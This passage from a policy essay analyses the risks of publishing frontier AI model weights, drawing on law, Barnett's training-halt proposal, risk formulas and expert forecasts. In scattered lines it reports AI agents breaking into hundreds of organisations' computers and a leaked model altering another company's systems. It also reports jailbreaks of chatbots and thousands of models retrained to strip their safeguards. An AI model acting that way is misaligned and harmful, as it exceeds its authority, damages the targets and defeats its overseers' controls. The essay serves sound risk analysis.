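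A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on a server, so that nobody can run the whole model without that server. In experiments on small models, attackers easily reconstructed the hidden part when it was a small share of the model. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model would have to stay hidden. Splitting the model also makes it slower, because the two parts have to exchange data continually.

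Vetted access, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, limits a model or its riskiest abilities to people the developer has checked.

In testing under tampering, a developer retrains its own model to be as harmful as possible, then uses the result to decide whether the model is safe to publish. The test prevents misuse only if the developer withholds a model that fails. The decision depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss was about as good at biology as existing open models, which suggests that publishing gpt-oss added little danger. But if every developer compares its model only with the best open model already available, the danger can grow through a series of small steps. Ten successive releases, each 5% better than the last, add up to an improvement of 63%.

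Finally, a developer can keep a model for its own use. Customers then can't misuse it, although thieves and dishonest employees still might. Outside defenders can't use it either.

If another company publishes an equally capable model, staging, vetting and secrecy keep the first model from honest users while attackers download the second. Something like this happened with GPT-2 in 2019, though the model was too weak for it to matter much. OpenAI withheld the largest version for fear of misuse and published smaller versions in stages. Two researchers from Brown University published their own replication of the withheld model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

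Withholding a model's weights can still have some value after a comparable model has been released. Two models with the same average score may differ greatly in biology, so withholding the one that is better at it still denies attackers some capability. Account checks on the withheld model still stop people who can't run a huge model themselves, at least until somebody offers the released one as a service without safeguards. Defenders can also still use the results of tampering tests to learn what attackers can now do.

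### What the law covers in December 2026

Of the main rules in force or proposed, only the EU's AI Act clearly applies to a developer's decision to publish weights. China's draft export controls might also apply.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free, open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, roughly enough to train 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents,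 whether or not they publish the weights.

The Commission could therefore act against a dangerous open release, but an order issued after publication can't recall copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Act's voluntary code of practice recognizes that published models are hard to monitor. The code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

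The US has a voluntary review. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on this review does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model. Because the tests concern hacking, a model dangerous only in biology might not count as covered.

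Even this review seems to leave out open-weight models. Hess (2026) reported in August that American open-weight models were exempt, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published the framework in October.

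MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, shows how odd the exemption is. A testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can withdraw 1.1 but can't take back 1.2 once its weights are published.

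US export law has a similar gap. It was the basis for the June 12 order against Anthropic, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But an earlier export rule from January 2025 covered certain closed weights and excluded published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later. A new rule requiring a licence to publish would face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but either way, Vagle (2026) recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

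On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, the government could refuse permission before a release, which no American rule now allows. But a simplified licence may be a formality, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

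The Republican chairs of two US House committees focus more on who uses Chinese models than on who publishes them. Their November 20 report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Tao's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the US government had already ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. These measures may protect American agencies from a flawed or hostile model, but they don't stop a terrorist from downloading one.

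### Would a ban on published weights work?

Banning a model after its release may still make it harder to get. MacCarthy points out that most people download weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. Copies of a banned model would still circulate illegally, as stolen credit cards do, but governments also outlaw child pornography without expecting to delete every copy.

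To enforce such a ban, hosting sites would have to recognise a banned model after someone had renamed or retrained it. Casper and colleagues say that sites already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. They also describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which could help.

The comparison with other contraband works well for harms that grow with the number of offenders. If a ban stopped nine in ten would-be fraudsters from using a model, it would be a great success. Stopping nine in ten would-be bioterrorists would also be valuable, but the tenth could still start a pandemic. The people with the strongest motives are also the most likely to look for a hidden copy. A ban would therefore protect people much better if it took effect before the weights were published.

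### Barnett's case for stopping at training

Peter Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that even banning a model before its publication would come too late. If governments ever decided that AI had become too dangerous to develop further, he says, they would have to stop anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, because controlling such a model once it exists is much harder.

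A government might be able to monitor every site that could train a frontier model, but it could hardly monitor everywhere that could run one. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which today sit mostly in a small number of large data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few, since the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits in the combined memory of four to eight current data-centre chips.

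Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem either. Training spreads copies of the weights over many machines and saves many intermediate versions. The developer may want to keep a copy secretly, and could get one out far more easily than an outside thief could. Even an honest government that destroyed every copy would have no known way to prove to a rival that it had done so.

Barnett therefore proposes an international agreement that prohibits training models with more than a set amount of computing. Governments would move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and inspect one another's sites. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

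Barnett lists 15 developments that could take this option away and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability from longer running; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and spread without human help |
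| Difficult | Chips that governments can't find; new chip production they can't track; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; war, or a world with more independent AI powers |
| Reversible | Ways of fooling chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

The first item would eventually defeat a limit on computing if governments did nothing about research. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. The number of years until one chip could do it in the same time is

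$$\log_{3} 100{,}000 \approx 10.5 \quad \text{or} \quad \log_{60} 100{,}000 \approx 2.8.$$

Progress will probably not stay so steady, but without limits on research the agreement might last ten years, or less than three.

The argument is convincing if the aim is an agreement that rival governments can trust, but less so when applied to terrorists. A group planning a biological attack gains nothing from a model on a company's servers unless it can get past the safeguards or someone steals or publishes the weights. Keeping the weights private therefore protects people even if no foreign government can verify that they are private. The protection lasts only while every developer with an equally capable model has good security and doesn't publish its weights, which becomes less likely as more developers build such models.

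Barnett's plan would also be a heavy burden if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. It might involve regular interviews with AI researchers and, in extreme cases, military action against violators. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should prepare early. The first steps, such as protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips, are less burdensome than a halt and would be useful even without one. But because of the same uncertainty, governments that acted too broadly could stop a great deal of harmless work.

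### The case for publishing

People who defend open weights are often objecting, with good reason, to proposals like Barnett's, which would put a few governments and companies in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

Independent research depends on access to weights. A developer can refuse outsiders an account or forbid experiments that would embarrass it, but it can't do either to someone who has the weights. Much of what is known about removing safeguards and filtering data comes from researchers who could retrain a model and examine its internal workings. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* adds that open models make society more aware of what AI can do, which might help it prepare for more dangerous systems.

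Privacy is another reason. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and a dissident can use one without leaving a record for the police. In its 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed privacy among the main benefits of open models, along with letting less wealthy groups take part in research and reducing a few large developers' control of the market. Some people want a model that never refuses them, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes. Their motives can be innocent, since closed models also refuse honest researchers.

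The best argument for independence is the June 12 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a letter from one government to one company. A Brazilian firm that had built its business on either model would have had to stop or find a replacement that day, while a firm running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. An essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They can adapt an open model to their own languages and laws. The essay argues that if American companies stopped releasing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones.

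The economic benefits are probably large, but nobody has measured them well. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they admit that few studies look specifically at open-weight models. They also report that the code-sharing site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

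The most serious argument against withholding the best models is that it gives the companies that control them, and any government able to pressure those companies, an advantage over everyone else. A ruler who had the only strong hacking model could use it to spy on opponents, and a ruler with obedient AI soldiers and officials would need fewer people willing to do those jobs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that a group can turn a model that faithfully serves it against everyone else. Restricting weights to prevent misuse by small groups could therefore make misuse by the powerful easier, and outsiders could not examine the model involved.

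Open weights are only a partial remedy for this. Publishing a model lets others use it but doesn't give them the ability to build the next one, and the developer can stop publishing at any time. The largest models also need expensive chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) discusses an argument by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that open weights could even increase state power. If free models make it unprofitable to build frontier models, the state may end up providing AI as public infrastructure. The essay disagrees and favours a mix of open and closed models.

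Wider access also balances power better in some fields than in others. If a government has a strong hacking model, its opponents can use an equal one to find and fix flaws in their own software. But in biology, a second copy of the model doesn't protect anyone from a virus that somebody made with the first. People may reasonably accept some extra cybercrime to avoid depending on a few firms and states, but the deaths from a pandemic could outweigh any plausible benefit of publishing the ability to make such a virus.

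### Positions in between

Only a small part of the benefits of open models requires publishing the most dangerous abilities, so there is room for compromise.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered access, in which a model is released more widely only if its developers can show that the model is safe enough. They argue that a single rule for all open models makes little sense, since some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Another essay in Just Security recommends judging each model separately, because export controls on all open models would force developers to check every user's identity and would do little about domestic misuse. In 2024 NTIA recommended against immediate restrictions but wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. That was sensible when open models were weak, but it depends on the government noticing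 that a model is dangerous before someone publishes its weights.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning the US against broad restrictions on open models, according to an essay in Lawfare. Their position may not rule out a narrow restriction that applies only to models giving amateurs serious help with biological weapons. Nvidia also profits when more people buy chips to run their own models, so it has a financial stake in how the risks are judged.

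A compromise like this needs a test to identify models that are too dangerous. For open weights, the test has to include attempts to tamper with the model. Developers could then publish a version with the dangerous biology filtered out and keep the full version for vetted scientists. Filtering has achieved much less for hacking, so developers more often have to choose between publishing a model with that ability and delaying its release.

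### One permissive developer

Özcan and colleagues write that, as things stand, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish and another can publish a similar one with hardly any testing. The first company's restraint then only delays the release of such a model, and the length of the delay depends on how many others are still willing to publish.

Suppose five developers can build a model of a certain strength, and each one willing to publish it would do so at an unpredictable time, after six months on average. If $k$ of them are willing, the average wait for the first release is $6/k$ months.

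| Developers willing to publish | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 2 months |
| 2 | 3 months |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 0 | No release |

The first of the five developers to hold back delays the release by about nine days, which hardly seems worth losing customers for. The fourth delays it by three months, and the fifth prevents it altogether. So a developer that holds back alone makes almost no difference, even though all five together could stop the release. The last developer to decide also has the most to gain from publishing, because it would have the only strong open model on the market.

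Dangerous weights may be released even if every developer means well. Suppose ten developers honestly assess a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will publish it. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. One of their remedies is for each member of a group to follow the majority's judgement even when they privately disagree. Competing developers are unlikely to do that unless a government makes them.

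Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. American officials and companies often argue against regulating AI on the grounds that China won't. Another essay in Lawfare calls this a fallacy. China does regulate AI, although Özcan and colleagues note that its 2023 rules for open and closed models deal mainly with areas such as content and intellectual property. MacCarthy would make compliance with safety rules a condition for selling any model in the US, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give Chinese companies a reason to accept the rules and China a reason to negotiate about them. The US gives up this leverage by exempting open models.

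### Could the US and China agree?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But President Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these agreements limits the release of weights.

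A virus made with a Chinese model could kill people in China as easily as in the United States, and criminals can also use a downloaded hacking model against Chinese hospitals. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations that Chinese companies have stolen American technology.

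Restraint would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, though. The leading American companies sell access to closed models and would lose little if nobody published the weights of strong models. Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing theirs, so they would give up one of their main advantages. Chinese officials might well see an American proposal to stop as an attempt to protect American sales. Bessent's remark that a US lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models won't have reassured them. A serious offer would probably need to include something China wants, such as access to vaccines and defensive tools, or to the closed models.

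An agreement on release would be easier to verify than the agreement on training that Barnett proposes. Rival governments would need inspectors in data centres to find out whether someone was training a forbidden model, but anyone can see when a company publishes one. The governments could start with a narrow limit on biological abilities, measured with tests they had agreed on. A government could still cheat by leaking weights and blaming thieves, but it would have little reason to give terrorists a weapon they might use against its own people.

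Other countries could still break the agreement. France's Mistral also publishes weights, and cheaper training will allow more companies to do the same. Barnett thinks an agreement is plausible now because the US and China lead in AI and could each bring in their allies. An agreement will become harder to reach if AI development spreads to more countries, or if fewer countries side clearly with either power.

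## What would have to be true for safeguards to hold?

Keeping dangerous weights private is one of four ways to prevent a catastrophe. The others are that closed models could resist misuse until defenders are ready, open models could lack the dangerous knowledge, or downstream defences could stop most attacks regardless of which model the attacker has. None of these has to work perfectly. Some can replace one another, while others achieve little alone.

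### The four routes

On the closed-model route, safeguards must keep nearly all attackers from getting dangerous help from the strongest models, and defenders must finish preparing before anyone can download an equally capable one. Every strong closed model must be well guarded, because an attacker refused by one can try another, and the weights must not be stolen. Safeguards do not yet meet this standard for ordinary terrorism. Political Wire's *American AI Models Could Be Turned Against U.S* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from November that researchers got past the safety restrictions of four chatbots, which then produced information that someone could use to plan violence or attacks on economic institutions. This is weak evidence about pandemics, because developers have put more effort into safeguards for biology.

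In the missing-knowledge route, companies keep publishing weights, but only for models that never learned the dangerous material, like the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance*. The filtering has to work at the size of a frontier model, and the model must not be able to make up for the gap by searching the web. It also matters that nobody restores the knowledge and shares the result. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper counts about 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that people have deliberately retrained to remove safeguards. Restoring missing knowledge is much harder than removing refusals, but anyone who managed it could easily distribute the copy.

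The non-release route works only if every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model withholds the weights. Developers would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Tse and colleagues propose a standard under which developers would judge an open-weight model by how dangerous a well-resourced person could make it through retraining, and would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model.

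The downstream route does not depend on how the models behave. Sellers of DNA refuse suspicious orders, software companies fix flaws before attackers can use them, the police catch some malicious groups, and masks and clean air slow the spread of any pathogen that is released. This works only if nearly all sellers, companies and countries take part, because attackers can look for those that don't.

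### What can replace what

An attacker needs only one source of unguarded help. Imagine that 5% of attackers can jailbreak a strong closed model and that 90% can download and run an equally dangerous open one. If the two are independent, the share who can do at least one is

$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.10) = 0.905.$$

Perfect safeguards on the closed model would reduce this share only to 90%. If filtering or non-release left just 5% of attackers with a dangerous open model, the share would fall to about 10%, and failures of the closed model's safeguards would account for half of that.

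Once open models have caught up, good safeguards on closed models do little to prevent misuse unless developers also filter dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish or withhold models that have it. Either measure can replace the other, because a developer can safely publish a model that lacks the knowledge. The choice can differ by subject, so a developer might filter out dangerous biology but still have to withhold the model for a while because it is so good at hacking.

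Downstream defences could in principle replace all the other safeguards. The closed-model route also depends on them, because it only provides time. If defenders have built nothing when the lag runs out, the safeguards on closed models will have postponed the danger by some months without reducing it. Only permanent non-release or filtering that lasts avoids this dependence.

### A worked example

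A small model shows how much each kind of protection matters. Let $N$ be the number of serious attempts in a year and $a$ the share of attackers who have an unguarded model. An attempt succeeds with probability $s_1$ if the attacker has such a model and $s_0$ otherwise, unless downstream defences stop it, which they do in a share $d$ of cases. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

$$N \times [a\,s_1 + (1-a)\,s_0] \times (1-d).$$

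The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on assumptions of 20 attempts a year, which may be far more than occur today, and a 0.1% chance of success without an unguarded model.

| Attackers with an unguarded model ($a$) | Stopped downstream ($d$) | Catastrophes a year if $s_1$ = 1% | Catastrophes a year if $s_1$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.091 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.019 | 0.11 |
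| 90% | 95% | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.002 | 0.011 |

With $s_1$ at 1%, the world in the top row has a catastrophe about every 11 years. Taking the unguarded model away from most attackers increases the interval to about 53 years, and better downstream defences alone increase it to about 110.

Downstream defences do better in this example because they also stop attackers who never had an unguarded model. When $a$ is 10%, those attackers cause nearly half of the remaining risk. Even if nobody had an unguarded model, the expected number would fall only from 0.019 to 0.010. But the formula leaves out how hard each change would be. Raising $d$ from 50% to 95% might require getting every DNA company in the world to screen its orders, while a handful of developers could lower $a$.

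The last column shows what happens if models become ten times as useful to attackers. As models improve, the same safeguards prevent more harm but also let more through. If 10% of attackers still have access, the risk is 0.11, higher than the starting risk of 0.091. To get back to 0.019 by limiting access alone, developers would have to keep unguarded models from more than 99% of attackers. They could instead leave access at 10% if downstream defences stopped 91% of attempts.

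The formula also supports the lower threshold that Tse and colleagues want for open models. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.019 and half of all attempts are stopped downstream, a closed model that only 10% of attackers can jailbreak may give them at most a 1% chance of success. For an open model that 90% of them can use, the limit is 0.2%.

Published models of this kind have more parts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides an attack into six quantities, starting with the number of people who have the resources and the intent. It then estimates whether they succeed technically and operationally, whether the release grows into an epidemic, and how many people die. The estimates come from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Kempkey and colleagues use three quantities (attempts, success and severity) and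 judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the success rate and may make attacks more severe.

The formula above ignores severity, so it counts an attack that kills a million people the same as one that kills a billion. It therefore undervalues masks and vaccines, which may not prevent a catastrophe but can make it far smaller. The formula also treats $N$ as fixed, although a capable model could lead more people to try. If attempts doubled to 40 a year, every number in the table would double.

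### Protections that fail together

Averages can mislead when attackers differ in competence. Suppose an unguarded model gives two of the 20 attackers a 10% chance of success, while the other 18 have no chance with or without one. The average chance with a model is still 1%. Safeguards that stop 18 of the 20 from getting a model bring $a$ down to 10%. But if the two who still get one are the competent ones, and downstream defences stop half of all attempts, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year, the same as when all 20 had a model.

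This worry is realistic because the skills that help someone get past a safeguard also help with the rest of the project. A group that can run a 2.8-trillion-weight model on rented chips is probably better than average at buying equipment quietly. Safeguards that mainly stop impatient amateurs reduce the risk if amateurs with a good model are dangerous, as Dario Amodei fears, but they do much less if those amateurs would have failed anyway.

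Protections can also break down at the same time. In the bottom row of the table, both kinds work and the risk is 0.002 a year. If each kind has a 10% chance of falling back to its level in the top row, and the two breakdowns are independent, the average risk rises to 0.005. If a single cause always breaks both, the average rises to 0.011, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the one case in ten where both break down. Each kind has the same 10% chance of breaking down in either scenario, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

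Several things could make safeguards fail together. A war between major powers could end cooperation on both model release and disease surveillance. After a long quiet period, governments could stop paying for screening and companies could relax their safeguards. A single capable model, once public, could help people find jailbreaks in closed models and design around the software that checks DNA orders.

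Developers' control over their own systems is another shared weakness. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents belonging to four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into the computers of hundreds of companies and public bodies in 2026. No terrorist was behind these breaches, but a company that can't contain its own agents may also struggle to protect its weights. Downstream defences may also rely on some of the organisations the agents broke into.

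It helps to combine protections that don't all fail for the same reason. Training refusals into a model and adding a classifier both depend on the developer keeping the weights private. An air filter in a school works the same way whether an attacker used stolen weights, published weights or no AI at all. It also protects against natural epidemics, so a government has a reason to pay for it even when nobody is worried about AI.

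### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Nobody can measure the quantities in the formula directly, but researchers have asked experts to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under various assumptions.

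| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

If each annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline, 14% at 1.5% a year and 4% with the protections.

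The protections remove about nine-tenths of the increase that AI causes in the influenza scenario, which is the best support in either study for the idea that safeguards can work. But the package was demanding. Frontier models had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and the major economies had to make DNA companies screen both customers and orders. This combines the closed-model, non-release and downstream routes, and the survey gives no separate figure for any of them. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, so the conditions for the 0.4% figure are not met.

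The experts were also wrong about timing. Most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who took the survey literally should then have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices was a reason not to move that far. In a later survey with a different panel, Parry and colleagues asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. The forecasters then learned that people with models had finished the trial's core tasks no more often than people without them. Among the 65 who answered a second time, the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine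 raised them. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These forecasters would change their minds again if the evidence changed. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% without, they would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. At a success rate of 50%, they would put it at 1.3%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory roughly doubles their estimate. This makes sense if an attacker faces obstacles besides laboratory work. Their definition also includes accidents, such as a leak from a research laboratory, which safeguards against misuse would not prevent.

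*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

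For cyberattacks and weapons, the average estimate was 21% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. For AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that also includes accidents and misaligned systems, the average was 21.5% without those measures and 12% with them. The figures for the two categories should not be added, because one attack could count in both.

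A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. That is at least three times the highest estimate in the table above, even though a million deaths is a stricter threshold than 100,000. The gap is partly because the Delphi category is much broader. It covers both states and terrorists, includes autonomous weapons and viruses, and counts a large enough financial loss even if no one dies.

The averaging method also matters, because the Delphi study reports means, which a few very worried people can raise a lot, while the forecasting surveys report medians. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the mean could be far above the median. The Delphi experts also gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, which suggests that many overestimated small probabilities. Saeri and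 colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

Comparing their two scenarios is more useful than looking at either number alone. Experts estimated that moderate measures would remove just over 40% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, far less than the package in the biology survey. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also note that high estimates have more room to fall. Still, both studies fit the idea that ordinary effort leaves much of the danger in place, and that getting close to the baseline requires several strong measures together.

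### If models keep improving

All of these estimates could quickly go out of date if AI speeds up its own development. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's IPO filing, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Models that automate AI research would affect the four routes differently.

On the closed-model route, the effect of faster progress depends on which developers speed up. If only the leading American companies do, they might pull further ahead, and defenders with early access would have stronger tools for longer. If open-weight developers speed up as well, a five-month lag could shrink to two or three. Even if the lag stayed at five months, doubling the pace of progress would produce twice as many new abilities in that time, each needing its own defence. Models could help write and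 test software fixes at the new pace. They could also help design a vaccine, but a trial would still have to wait for people's immune systems to respond, and a legislature would still have to pass a screening law.

Better models can also make better monitors, but attackers can use a capable open model to search continuously for jailbreaks in a closed one. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break today may then take an attacker no personal effort. The developer has an advantage because it can see the search happening and ban the accounts, as long as the attacker cannot easily get new ones.

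Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data looks like a weaker safeguard when the model can do AI research. Filtering is hard to undo partly because someone has to assemble good training material and retrain the model competently. An agent that can do both could restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model, or even to itself, with little help from its owner. It would still need the facts, and if these are public, filtering might delay it by only days. If they exist only in unpublished laboratory results, the model would have to work them out, which is much harder in virology than in hacking.

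Automated research threatens the non-release route by making powerful models cheaper to train. If each capable developer has a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five developers and 92% with 50. Cheaper training raises this risk by increasing the number of capable developers, even if each company remains as careful as before. Restraint by a leading company can slow this somewhat. Pazzanese reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. If the pause also slows companies that learn from OpenAI's models, it gives defenders a little more time, but it doesn't stop companies that develop their own methods.

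The downstream route is weakened least, because it never depended on keeping models away from anybody. But a better model can still redesign a toxin to get past screening, or find a seller who doesn't check. If automated laboratories took orders from strangers, a model might also make up for the laboratory skills that most amateurs lack, so those laboratories would have to check their customers as DNA companies do. Physical measures are more robust, since a good mask filters particles however the virus was designed. A designer could choose a disease that spreads in some other way, but that rules out many of the fastest-spreading ones.

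As models become more capable, protection against misuse therefore depends less on the models themselves and more on defenses outside them. Filtering and non-release can still be very useful because they give people time to build those defenses, particularly in biology, where even two or three years might be enough to stockpile masks, fit air filters and extend screening to most sellers. They are much less useful if nobody does this work in that time.

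### Signs to watch

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) imagine that such an attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. They offer two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. An actual attack would show which predictions were right, and so which protections had failed.

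In the interview with Pazzanese, Casper defines a major event as terrorism that uses AI and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. Casper says it is fairly easy to predict that the attack will probably use biological, chemical or cyber means, and that the model will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

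If an attacker succeeded with a closed model that had strong safeguards and close monitoring, Casper's expectation about the source of an attack would be wrong, and keeping models closed would look much less effective. An attack using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would be less surprising, but it would matter a great deal whether the developer had filtered out the relevant knowledge. If so, investigators would want to know whether the attacker had restored that knowledge by retraining the model, found it on the web or never needed it.

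The expectation about means could also be wrong. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that the jihadist group Boko Haram has already integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. Three in five AI models failed a terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. An organised group that already knows how to use guns and explosives could kill more than 50 people with some help from a chatbot, long before anyone manages an attack with a virus. That would be a major event by Casper's definition, but it would mainly show that developers had concentrated on guarding against the rarest weapons. It would not be evidence that catastrophic misuse had become easy.

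Investigators will also have to establish that AI made a difference. Mowshowitz reports that hackers took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the autumn of 2026. The loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold, but a large theft isn't necessarily terrorism, and the attackers might have done it without a model. If people count every big incident in which someone used a chatbot, whether or not it helped, the predictions will seem to come true too easily.

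Other signs could appear before any attack. Keeping models closed would be a stronger safeguard if the cheapest capable model were as hard to jailbreak as the best-guarded one. The most informative test of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data would be a long comparison of agents trained with and without the filtering, all able to search the web. Withholding weights would look more workable if a developer publicly held back an open-weight model because of its biology results and its competitors then did the same. Beyond the models themselves, governments could hire testers to place suspicious DNA orders and publish how many companies filled them.

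A repeat of the novice trial would be especially useful because Parry and colleagues already have forecasts of what different results would mean for the risk. If 25% of novices with current models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the panel's forecasts would imply that the risk had more than doubled. Governments could then act on a laboratory result before people died.

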